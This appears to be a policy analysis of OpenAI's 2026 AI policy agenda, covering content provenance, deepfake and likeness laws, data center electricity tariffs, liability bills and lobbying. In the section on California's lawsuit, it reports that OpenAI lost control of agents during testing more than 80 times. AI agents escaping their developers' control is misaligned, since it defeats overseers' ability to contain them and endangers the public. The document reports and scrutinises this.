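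SB 1000 was also meant to end companies' duty to offer users a visible label. Its author, State Senator Josh Becker, worried that visible labels make people assume unlabeled content is real. That concern is reasonable, given how much AI content the platforms failed to label in March. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for an ordinary person to learn where a picture came from. The agenda includes no position on visible labels, except in political advertising.

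The biggest difference is that OpenAI asks for a legal duty only on AI tools, although its own labels are of little use if platforms discard them. In California, from January 1, 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data and may not knowingly strip it from uploads. AB 2713, which became law on September 30, revises these duties and limits them to data that follows recognized standards, according to CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that camera makers will have separate duties starting in 2028.

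The EU also goes further, because its marking rules cover text. On June 11, eight days after publishing the agenda, OpenAI endorsed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI asked regulators to rely on methods that work in practice. A fair reason to treat text separately is that the California committee found it far less clear how to watermark it.

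Neither law will stop a determined forger. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can often switch off the marking, which leaves platforms with no signal to detect. Provenance rules are more useful for the large amount of AI content that people post without trying to hide its origin.

### Sora and the right to a likeness

OpenAI had its own dispute over likeness soon after it released Sora 2 in the fall of 2025. It required people to opt in before users could imitate their voice or appearance, but users still generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and talent agencies published a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened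 its guardrails. A few days earlier, it had agreed to take down videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained, according to NPR (2025).

By March 2026, OpenAI was putting visible or invisible signals of origin into every Sora video. Users could upload pictures of people only after declaring that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026). A user could make that declaration falsely.

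OpenAI announced the end of Sora a day after it described these safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* reports that the company cited computing demand and a need to focus. Money is a more likely explanation than the complaints about deepfakes, since Forbes had estimated that making the videos cost $15 million a day (Semafor, *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app*, 2026). Civil society groups pointed out that the shutdown did nothing for people already harmed by existing videos (Field, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, 2026). When OpenAI asked for likeness rules in June, it had already dropped the product that had caused it the most trouble over likenesses.

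The dispute led OpenAI to join the union and the agencies in supporting the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In its agenda, OpenAI doesn't name the bill and asks only for protection against "harmful misuse". The bill is stronger because it would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, so an unauthorized replica could be illegal even if it did little harm. The right could last up to 70 years after death, and platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026).

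The bill excludes parody, criticism and news reporting, as OpenAI wants, but someone has to decide what counts as parody. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026) describes the procedure for disputes. Suppose a comedian posts a fake video of a mayor singing, and the platform takes it down at the mayor's demand. If the comedian replies that it is parody, the platform forwards the reply to the mayor and restores the video unless the mayor sues within 14 days. A comedian who knowingly made a false claim would owe at least $25,000.

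This could work badly for both sides. Two weeks is very little time for a private person to find a lawyer and sue, but a joke about this week's council meeting may no longer matter two weeks later. Platforms that face large damages would also have good reason to remove content before checking whether a complaint is valid. Three Republican senators raised free speech concerns, and Ted Cruz wanted to protect political satire. The Senate Judiciary Committee still approved the bill unanimously on June 18, but it needs to pass the full Senate and the House before the current Congress ends.

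### Intimate images: the sharer or the tool

Most of OpenAI's third request was already law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The FTC enforces the deadline and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. The stronger remedies OpenAI calls for would add to the law, but the company does not specify any.

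The removal rule has weaknesses. In *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, Thakker (2026) worries mainly that platforms will delete lawful material, because the act does not require them to verify complaints. Sex workers could lose accounts they depend on for income. Thakker also points out that platforms find copies by their hashes, and that even a small alteration changes a hash. Some matching systems tolerate small alterations, but they would not recognize a newly generated fake of the same person, so a victim may have to report each new image.

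The US act applies to sharing, but since December 2 the EU has also banned selling or using AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers services without sufficient safeguards against such use, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), so it matters to general image generators like OpenAI's. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

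This approach is much broader than the agenda's. If a boy uses an app to undress a photo of a classmate and keeps the result on his phone, he has not distributed anything, and OpenAI's proposed crime would not apply to him or to the company behind the app. A ban on the app could prevent the image from being made. People had downloaded such apps 483 million times by April 2026, according to Legal 500.

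Enforcement has started slowly. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators they need, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

An American ban on tools would also have to survive in court. Minnesota passed one, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in July. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or for undressing apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. This objection supports a narrower ban, and OpenAI could have proposed one limited to products designed or advertised for undressing people.

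### Deceptive political content

OpenAI's fourth request has the weakest legal prospects in the United States. In 2024 California passed three laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label deceptive content before elections, another banned people from distributing certain deceptive material, and the third required disclosure in campaign materials that use AI. Legal challenges have blocked the first two, according to the Assembly committee. X sued over the platform law on free speech grounds, but a federal court struck down much of it in 2025 because federal law overrode it, Pillsbury reports.

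OpenAI's proposed ban resembles the second law but would apply only to people who intend to mislead voters. Requiring intent would protect satire and honest mistakes, and might help the ban survive a legal challenge, but it would also make cases hard to prove. In July 2024 Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire", and two days later he said it was satire. Under OpenAI's ban, a prosecutor would have had to show that he meant people to believe it.

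Disclosure rules are easier to defend because they let the ad run. But they mostly affect campaigns that are willing to obey them. They would have done little about the fake recordings of a leading candidate seeming to boast of rigging the vote, which spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

OpenAI can act on its own products without waiting for a court. It bans the use of its tools for deceptive campaigning, and its new advertising business does not run political ads, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*.

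## Who should pay for data centers, and what should host communities get?

OpenAI wants data centers to pay the electricity costs they cause, and wants nearby communities to get jobs, information and some influence over the plans. In November it made its own promises much more detailed. They apply only to future sites that OpenAI both owns and operates, so they won't cover its giant project in Ohio, which another company will own.

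### Tariffs, disclosure and union labor

In the agenda, OpenAI calls for large load tariffs to cover "the incremental costs" of data centers, meaning costs that electricity companies would not otherwise have. State utility commissions, which already approve what electricity companies may charge, would have to create the tariffs.

OpenAI also wants developers to disclose their water and electricity use and their agreements with governments. It would allow exceptions for security, "commercial sensitivities", trade secrets and proprietary information. A developer could argue that its tax break or power price is commercially sensitive, so a law would have to specify who decides what qualifies. Developers would also report on their environmental practices, such as low-emission backup generators and cooling systems that reuse water.

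In the agenda, OpenAI supports incentives to hire registered apprentices and to sign project labor agreements, in which builders and unions settle pay and conditions before construction starts. It also wants predictable tax rules that treat all industries alike and hold companies to their commitments. The agenda doesn't specify how large a tax break a data center should get, or whether a company should repay it if it doesn't create the jobs it promised.

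Some of OpenAI's promises predate the agenda. In January it said residents and local officials would help shape a plan for each Stargate campus, a week after Microsoft made similar promises about energy costs, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). Sen. Jon Husted's office (2026) lists OpenAI among the seven companies behind the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), President Trump calls on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need. The pledge is not legally binding, as Shapero notes in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*.

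### How a data center can raise a household's bill

Electricity companies normally recover the cost of new power lines from all their customers over many years. That is reasonable when thousands of homes and shops each use a little more power, but a single large data center can need as much electricity as a city.

Suppose an electric company serves 500,000 households that each pay $150 a month. A developer asks it to connect a 500-megawatt data center, which requires $600 million of new lines and substations. The company recovers the $600 million over 20 years, or $30 million a year. These figures are invented, and the example ignores interest, profits and other businesses.

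The data center will use 40% of the electricity the company sells. If customers share the $30 million cost in proportion to their use, the data center pays $12 million a year and households pay $18 million. That adds $36 a year to each household's costs, raising its monthly bill from $150 to $153. Under a large load tariff, the data center pays the full $30 million and the household bill stays at $150.

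Suppose the data center closes after five years, with $450 million still to pay. If the tariff charged only for electricity used, the income would stop and the households would have to pay the whole $30 million a year, raising their bills to $155. A good tariff therefore includes a minimum payment that the developer owes for all 20 years, even if it uses no power.

At a House hearing in April, a witness named Falcone said that existing customers should not give large ones a "free option" to request service, have utilities build for them and then not use the service. Beecher Local's *Energy industry insiders advise lawmakers on supporting AI growth, protecting ratepayers* (2026) reports that he recommended minimum payments, deposits and collateral. Collateral matters because a bankrupt developer may not be able to make the minimum payments. Nick Myers, who chairs Arizona's utility commission,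 said at the same hearing that he wanted letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the developer does not.

| Monthly household bill | Data center open | Data center closes after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | $153 | $155 |
| Tariff without a minimum payment | $150 | $155 |
| Tariff with a minimum payment; developer goes bankrupt and left $300 million in collateral | $150 | $151.67 |
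| Tariff with a minimum payment; developer or its bank pays in full | $150 | $150 |

A tariff like this does not cover every way a data center can affect prices. In much of the country, power plants sell electricity in a wholesale market, where the most expensive plant needed at any moment sets the price for all of them. A data center that has paid for its own power lines can still push up this price. If the price rose by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $4.50 more, which exceeds its share of the cost of the new lines in the example.

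OpenAI's promise not to increase electricity prices covers this effect too. The tariffs it asks for might not cover it, because a commission may not count a higher market price as a cost that one customer created. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to add new power supply as fast as it adds demand, or use less power when it is scarce.

A data center can also lower bills. If the grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for existing lines, so everyone else's share falls.

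### Evidence on electricity prices

American households are paying more for electricity, but it is unclear how much of the increase comes from data centers. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (Castor, 2026) that bills had risen by over 18% on average in a year and a half. She cited this increase to argue for her data center legislation, but the figure covers every cause of higher bills. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) reports that it is hard to determine how much residential customers pay for the new infrastructure and how much they benefit from it.

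The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that customers in 13 states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for new transmission lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Bill to Offset Data Centers' Impact on Energy Costs Introduced* (2026). Data centers account for only part of that cost, because they were only part of the reason for the lines. The industry denies that data centers are responsible for rising prices, PYMNTS reports.

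In Oregon, an electricity company raised data centers' bills by 30% and cut residential costs by 1.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*. This shows that regulators and utilities can move costs from one group to the other. But 1.3% of a $150 bill is about $2, so tariffs probably won't reverse an 18% increase.

Tariffs should matter more for costs that customers do not yet pay. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5% now, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*. Some states acted before OpenAI published the agenda. Clean Energy Group (2026) reports that Florida and Tennessee enacted laws in May to stop data centers from passing their costs to other customers.

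### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act on June 18, two weeks after OpenAI published the agenda. Under the bill's proposed standard, customers that need 100 megawatts or more would pay the full cost of the upgrades they require, even if they later used less power or left the system, according to Sen. Jon Husted's office in *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (2026).

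State regulators would have to consider the standard but could reject it. The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16. Two weeks later, it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, with only four Democrats in favor, KSL reports in *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said, "They want it optional, which means zero," according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Democrats preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would require large data centers to pay.

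The election also influenced the vote. Husted, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the Senate bill, was in a close race, and his opponent ran ads calling him the "face of data centers". Democrats knew that passing the bill could help him, according to the Associated Press's *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026).

Other critics thought the bill covered too few companies. In July, E&E News's *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reported that lawmakers had reduced its scope. Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) argues that other large customers should follow the same rule as data centers. The objection is fair, since a steel mill that needs a $600 million upgrade can raise its neighbors' bills as much as a data center that needs the same upgrade.

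Microsoft and Google endorsed the act and Amazon supported "the idea" behind it, according to Portuondo's *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position, which is a little surprising because the act would codify the principles of the pledge OpenAI signed in March, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction*. OpenAI's agenda is closer to Schumer's position than to the act on one important point, since OpenAI wants regulators to be required to create the tariffs.

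Strict rules could also lead developers to build off the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center that Amazon is developing in West Texas with no grid connection. If Amazon completes it, the site would probably emit more carbon than any other in the country. Pomerantz wants governments to offer faster connections to data centers that pay for and use power in ways that benefit everyone. Because electricity companies' profits are at stake, he expects them to oppose such reforms at least as strongly as developers do.

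### Opposition from left and right

About six in ten Americans want to limit the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans, the Associated Press reports. In an NBC News poll of 7,105 adults, 70% opposed building AI data centers in their neighborhoods. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures cited by Bass from the research group Data Center Watch.

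On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. They supported restrictions or rejected development in 40 of them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026). Texas voters elected Gina Hinojosa governor, a Democrat who wants a moratorium on data center construction and an end to the industry's tax breaks. In August, OpenAI had written to her predecessor, Greg Abbott, about its commitment to responsible development in the state (OpenAI, 2026). Bass reports that Democratic wins in several governor's races could expose half of the country's proposed AI data center additions to stricter local scrutiny.

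Better tariffs would meet only some of these objections. People near a site also worry about noise and water, and some dislike AI itself. About six in ten House voters told the ABC News Voter Poll that AI is bad for society, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026). Company offers of lower bills and free school lunches may not win these voters over.

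### The November promises

OpenAI responded to the backlash on November 5 with *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, a post that introduced two documents. The National Community Compact contains the company's promises about its own sites. In the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, OpenAI asks federal, state and local governments to turn similar promises into rules for all developers.

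OpenAI will publish a local compact for each new site and report every year on whether it has kept to the terms. Residents will have a named contact and be able to comment while the plans can still change. The company will provide financial assurances before major spending begins, to protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project. These assurances fill a gap in the June agenda, which called for data centers to pay their costs but did not address early closure.

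OpenAI also promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements, which developers often sign with local officials to keep plans secret. It will still seek "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information" (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). These exceptions are almost as broad as those in June, so a town could still be unable to tell residents what OpenAI will pay for power.

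Accounts differ on when OpenAI will publish the construction plans and noise studies. Deutscher writes that it will do so before construction begins, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* and InfoCom say before operations begin. The timing matters because residents who learn about a noisy cooling system after its installation can do little more than complain.

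In the blueprint, OpenAI asks states to require large customers to cover the costs they add, and to protect everyone else if a project fails. It wants faster grid connections for data centers that can safely reduce their demand when power is short, a bargain much like the one Pomerantz proposes. It also wants Congress to speed up transmission projects and restore tax incentives for clean electricity, and companies to publish figures on water, energy, noise and hiring.

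According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI chose the name "compute campuses" to provoke and to distinguish its sites from older data centers. OpenAI believes these sites can transform local economies, and the Ohio project is a good place to test that belief.

### Pike County, Ohio

In August OpenAI (2026) agreed to use about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, in Appalachian Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

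The first 800 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the total, should arrive in 2028 and will largely use the utility AEP's existing equipment. The rest requires new transmission lines and new power plants, including some that burn natural gas. OpenAI says SB Energy will pay the full cost of the lines and grid upgrades and will not pass it on to other customers. OpenAI also says more generally that the project will pay its own energy costs, but does not explain who will finance the power plants or what happens if they open late.

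There is also a risk of early closure. OpenAI will start paying only when capacity is ready, and it expects to fund the lease from business growth and investors' money. Nvidia, which makes the chips, will provide credit support for the construction of the first 4.25 gigawatts. That should help SB Energy borrow, but OpenAI mentions no collateral for Ohio's electricity customers.

OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 permanent jobs, or about 300 permanent jobs per gigawatt. The permanent jobs could still matter a great deal in a poor rural county if local people get them. OpenAI and SB Energy promise only to "work to prioritize" local workers. We can't yet compare these numbers with results because the first capacity is more than a year away.

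The tax terms are the least clear part of the deal. OpenAI expects the project to generate "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes over its lifetime, mainly for schools, but does not say whether the project gets tax breaks. Without that information, residents can't tell whether Ohio is being paid enough to host it.

OpenAI values the community benefits at more than $160 million. OpenAI and SB Energy will each contribute $40 million in grants. The other $84 million is credits for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which it is offering to about 844,000 students across Ohio. So more than half of the package is OpenAI's own product, and most of the students offered it live far from the data center.

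The National Community Compact does not automatically apply to the Pike County site because SB Energy will own and operate it. OpenAI is preparing a separate Ohio Community Compact and promises annual reports on hiring, water and energy. Many of OpenAI's promises in Pike County resemble those in the national compact, but SB Energy would have to carry out the most expensive ones.

### Georgia and Michigan

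For another data center it plans in Effingham County, Georgia, OpenAI has made a stronger commitment than a promise on a website. Its agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high, Gairola reports in *OpenAI Pledges to Shield American Households From AI Data Center Power Costs*. Utilities build their systems for the few hours when people use the most power, so a customer that can use less during those hours may save them from building another plant.

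Residents there also helped design a $4.8 million grant to provide free school meals to all 14,000 students in the county, according to InfoCom. That is about $340 per student.

The project in Saline, Michigan, which OpenAI is developing with Oracle, has gone less smoothly. OpenAI's January plan cited its work in Michigan and Wisconsin as an early example of protecting other customers from rate increases, according to Gend's *Stargate Community*. But Saline residents have complained about the risks to their grid and water supply, The Free Press Journal reports. Their complaints don't show that OpenAI has broken its promise. To check that, residents would need the terms of OpenAI's power contract and several years of bills.

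## What does the agenda leave out, and does OpenAI's political activity match it?

The agenda omits copyright, military use, surveillance, adults' privacy and open-weight models, and it barely covers liability. OpenAI lobbies Congress on two of these subjects, copyright and privacy. Its president also helped fund a super PAC that spent millions of dollars opposing the sponsor of a state law the agenda recommends.

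OpenAI calls its list of priorities "not exhaustive", so an omission does not prove that the company has no position or wants to hide one. Its position on several of the omitted subjects appears in other documents.

### Copyright and training data

Developers copy an enormous amount of text to train a language model, much of it under copyright. American law allows copying without permission if the use is "fair". Courts decide this case by case, partly by asking whether the copying harms the market for the original. Authors and newspapers have sued OpenAI, arguing that training on their work without payment is not fair use.

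In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI asked the government to preserve American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material and warned that the country could otherwise lose its lead to China (Lehane, 2025). Chinese developers may ignore American copyright, which is a reason to allow the copying, but it does not settle whether creators should be paid. Congress could allow the training and set a fee, as it does for musicians who record someone else's song. A fee would cost OpenAI money, and smaller developers might find it harder to pay.

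In the agenda, OpenAI does not say whether it thinks it may train on novelists' books for free. It comes closest in the section on deepfakes, where it supports protecting people's voices and likenesses and writes that AI can empower artists and small studios.

### Military use, surveillance and privacy

OpenAI has mostly argued that the government should use more AI, and sooner. In its summary of the March 2025 proposals, OpenAI pointed to China's targets for AI in public administration, security and the military, and urged the US government to adopt frontier tools as fast as private companies do. In the federal blueprint, OpenAI calls for stronger export controls on chips and enough computing capacity to deploy frontier systems "when national security demands it".

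The agenda proposes no legal limits on autonomous weapons or on using AI to watch citizens. OpenAI has its own limits on military use, and Broadband Breakfast reported in November that Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now leads that work. But a company can loosen its own rules, and they do not bind its competitors. The omission also fits poorly with the agenda's first principle of resisting AI's potential to concentrate power, because a government that used AI to read everyone's messages would be concentrating power.

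The agenda covers teenagers' data and asks for age checks that protect privacy. It proposes no rules on how long a company may keep adults' conversations, whether it may train on them, or when the police may see them. These conversations can be sensitive, since some people talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. The FTC has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their privacy policies and security incidents, according to Infobae.

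### Open-weight models

Three months after the agenda, OpenAI gave its position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In his September essay, Lehane wrote that America needs both open and closed models, and that OpenAI had signed a public letter supporting this view. He considers open models useful for cyber defense and for customers who must keep their data on their own systems. He thinks most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier.

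In the same essay, though, Lehane expects open models to come closer to today's frontier. OpenAI can change ChatGPT or switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a test before release matters more for an open model. But CAISI could not block a release under the federal blueprint, and a developer could publish the weights of a model that had done very badly on the test. OpenAI has not explained why the same rule should apply to releases that a company can reverse and to those it cannot.

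### The Illinois liability bill

The agenda uses the word "liability" only for people who deliberately try to produce or obtain child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also supports stronger remedies for victims of intimate deepfakes and "enforceable accountability" for developers that neglect their safety duties. The agenda does not say who should compensate people when an AI system injures them.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had supported a bill that would have settled this question largely in developers' favor. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting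 on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before releasing the model, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Suppose a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen that kills 150 people, and the families prove that the developer was careless because it had not run a test that its competitors run. In an ordinary negligence case, that can be enough to win damages. Under SB 3444, if the test was not part of the developer's own protocol, the families would lose unless they could show that the developer had been reckless. If the pathogen had killed 50 people and injured nobody else, the bill would not have applied and the families could have sued for negligence. The bill could therefore make it harder to hold a developer liable for the larger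 disaster than for the smaller one.

OpenAI could also have met the conditions easily. A developer with a suitable protocol would satisfy them by agreeing to the EU's safety rules or making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both. Lehane had also asked California for a similar shortcut in August 2025.

Law professors objected to the low standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, but OpenAI defended it as a way to reduce serious risks while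 still getting the technology to people and businesses. Wired described OpenAI's support as a change of strategy, according to an excerpt in *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026), because the company had previously opposed bills that could make AI companies liable and was now backing one that would shield them.

In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", Miller reports. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help harmonize safety rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

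The text of the bill makes this explanation hard to accept. The shield was its central provision, and developers had to publish the protocol and the report only if they wanted that shield. Without it, the bill would have required almost nothing of them. OpenAI may have had other reasons to support the bill, but the bill was only six pages long and OpenAI testified for it, so the company presumably knew what it mainly did.

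The bill never came to a vote. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, the much stricter bill that became law in July.

### From one safe harbor to "no blanket safe harbors"

In its federal blueprint, dated eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and give companies no "blanket safe harbors". This is clearly better for victims than Illinois's SB 3444, but a supporter of that bill could have argued that its shield was not a "blanket" one because it came with conditions.

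The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of the blueprint to define. Liability would give companies a financial reason to take the plan's other duties seriously, but OpenAI states it as a single principle. Congress would have to decide whether developers should be liable only when they were careless or even when they were careful, whether passing an audit protects a company in court, and how to divide responsibility between a developer and a criminal who used its model.

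The state laws that OpenAI recommends do not answer these questions either. None of them gives victims a right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims would have to rely on older laws. SB 1119, which OpenAI also supported, lets families sue, but only in cases involving children and companion chatbots.

### California takes OpenAI to court

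On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, using existing law rather than a new AI law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that endangers a whole community.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself reported these cases to his office and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.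 No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked extensively and transparently to address the problem.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities he names, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter most to the company.

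In the suit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. OpenAI can change its position on a bill without breaking any law, but under California law it may have to pay for misleading statements about how it tests its models.

OpenAI's preemption plan would not clearly prevent a suit like this one. It covers state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", and California did not write its unfair competition law for AI. But a company could argue that a state regulates those risks when it uses that law to control AI testing. Congress could prevent the dispute by stating that general consumer protection and injury laws still apply. OpenAI's rejection of blanket safe harbors would be more convincing if it supported such a provision.

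### Federal lobbying

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying has risen almost every quarter. Axios (2025) reported that the company spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025. It spent $1.53 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $560,000 | $1.02 million |
| April to June | $620,000 | $1.2 million |
| July to September | $920,000 | $1.53 million |
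| October to December | $890,000 | Not yet reported |

OpenAI's 2025 lobbying figures add up to $2.99 million, a total it passed in the first nine months of 2026. The 2025 figures leave out $150,000 that its nonprofit arm spent on lobbying in the second quarter of that year, as well as lobbying in state capitals, where OpenAI has had many of its most important policy fights.

Other companies spend more on lobbying. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Anthropic nearly $2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But OpenAI's in-house lobbying team in 2025 consisted of four former congressional staff members, Legis1 reports. One of them, Chan Park, had been general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright. OpenAI also hired outside firms, including DLA Piper for work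 on AI safety.

Companies must name the subjects they lobby on but can describe them very generally. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last three months of 2025, lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The company named the same subjects in early 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, a corporate-influence watchdog. In the third quarter it was more specific, discussing cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, and antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

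| Subject | In the agenda | Named in federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and oversight of frontier models | Yes | Yes, in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| Infrastructure | Yes, mainly energy costs and local communities | Yes, with cloud computing |
| Election deepfakes | Yes | Yes, through a bill it named in 2025 |
| Copyright | No | Yes |
| Privacy | For minors | Yes, without an age limit |
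| Antitrust protection for sharing information | No | Yes, in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Youth safety, schools, a stronger safety net | Yes | Not by name |

Copyright is the biggest omission from OpenAI's main policy statement. OpenAI named it in all six quarters from April 2025 to September 2026, making it one of the company's most consistent interests in Washington. The antitrust request is less surprising, because OpenAI had asked in the federal blueprint for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents.

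The last row of the table needs some caution because "artificial intelligence" could include almost anything, and OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the Labor Department in late 2025, perhaps about jobs. But other companies were more specific. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta and Google listed workforce training and bills on children's online safety, and that Microsoft listed AI in education. Anthropic later named the Ratepayer Protection Act.

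These lists cannot show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes, in discussing the third quarter, that a company that lists a subject may support a bill, oppose it or want one clause changed. The filings also do not divide the money by subject. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks AI companies lobby as much to deter regulation as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). She may be right, but OpenAI's spending totals alone do not prove it.

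### Leading the Future

The argument over OpenAI's political money is mostly about money that the company says is not its own. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The firm is an investor in OpenAI.

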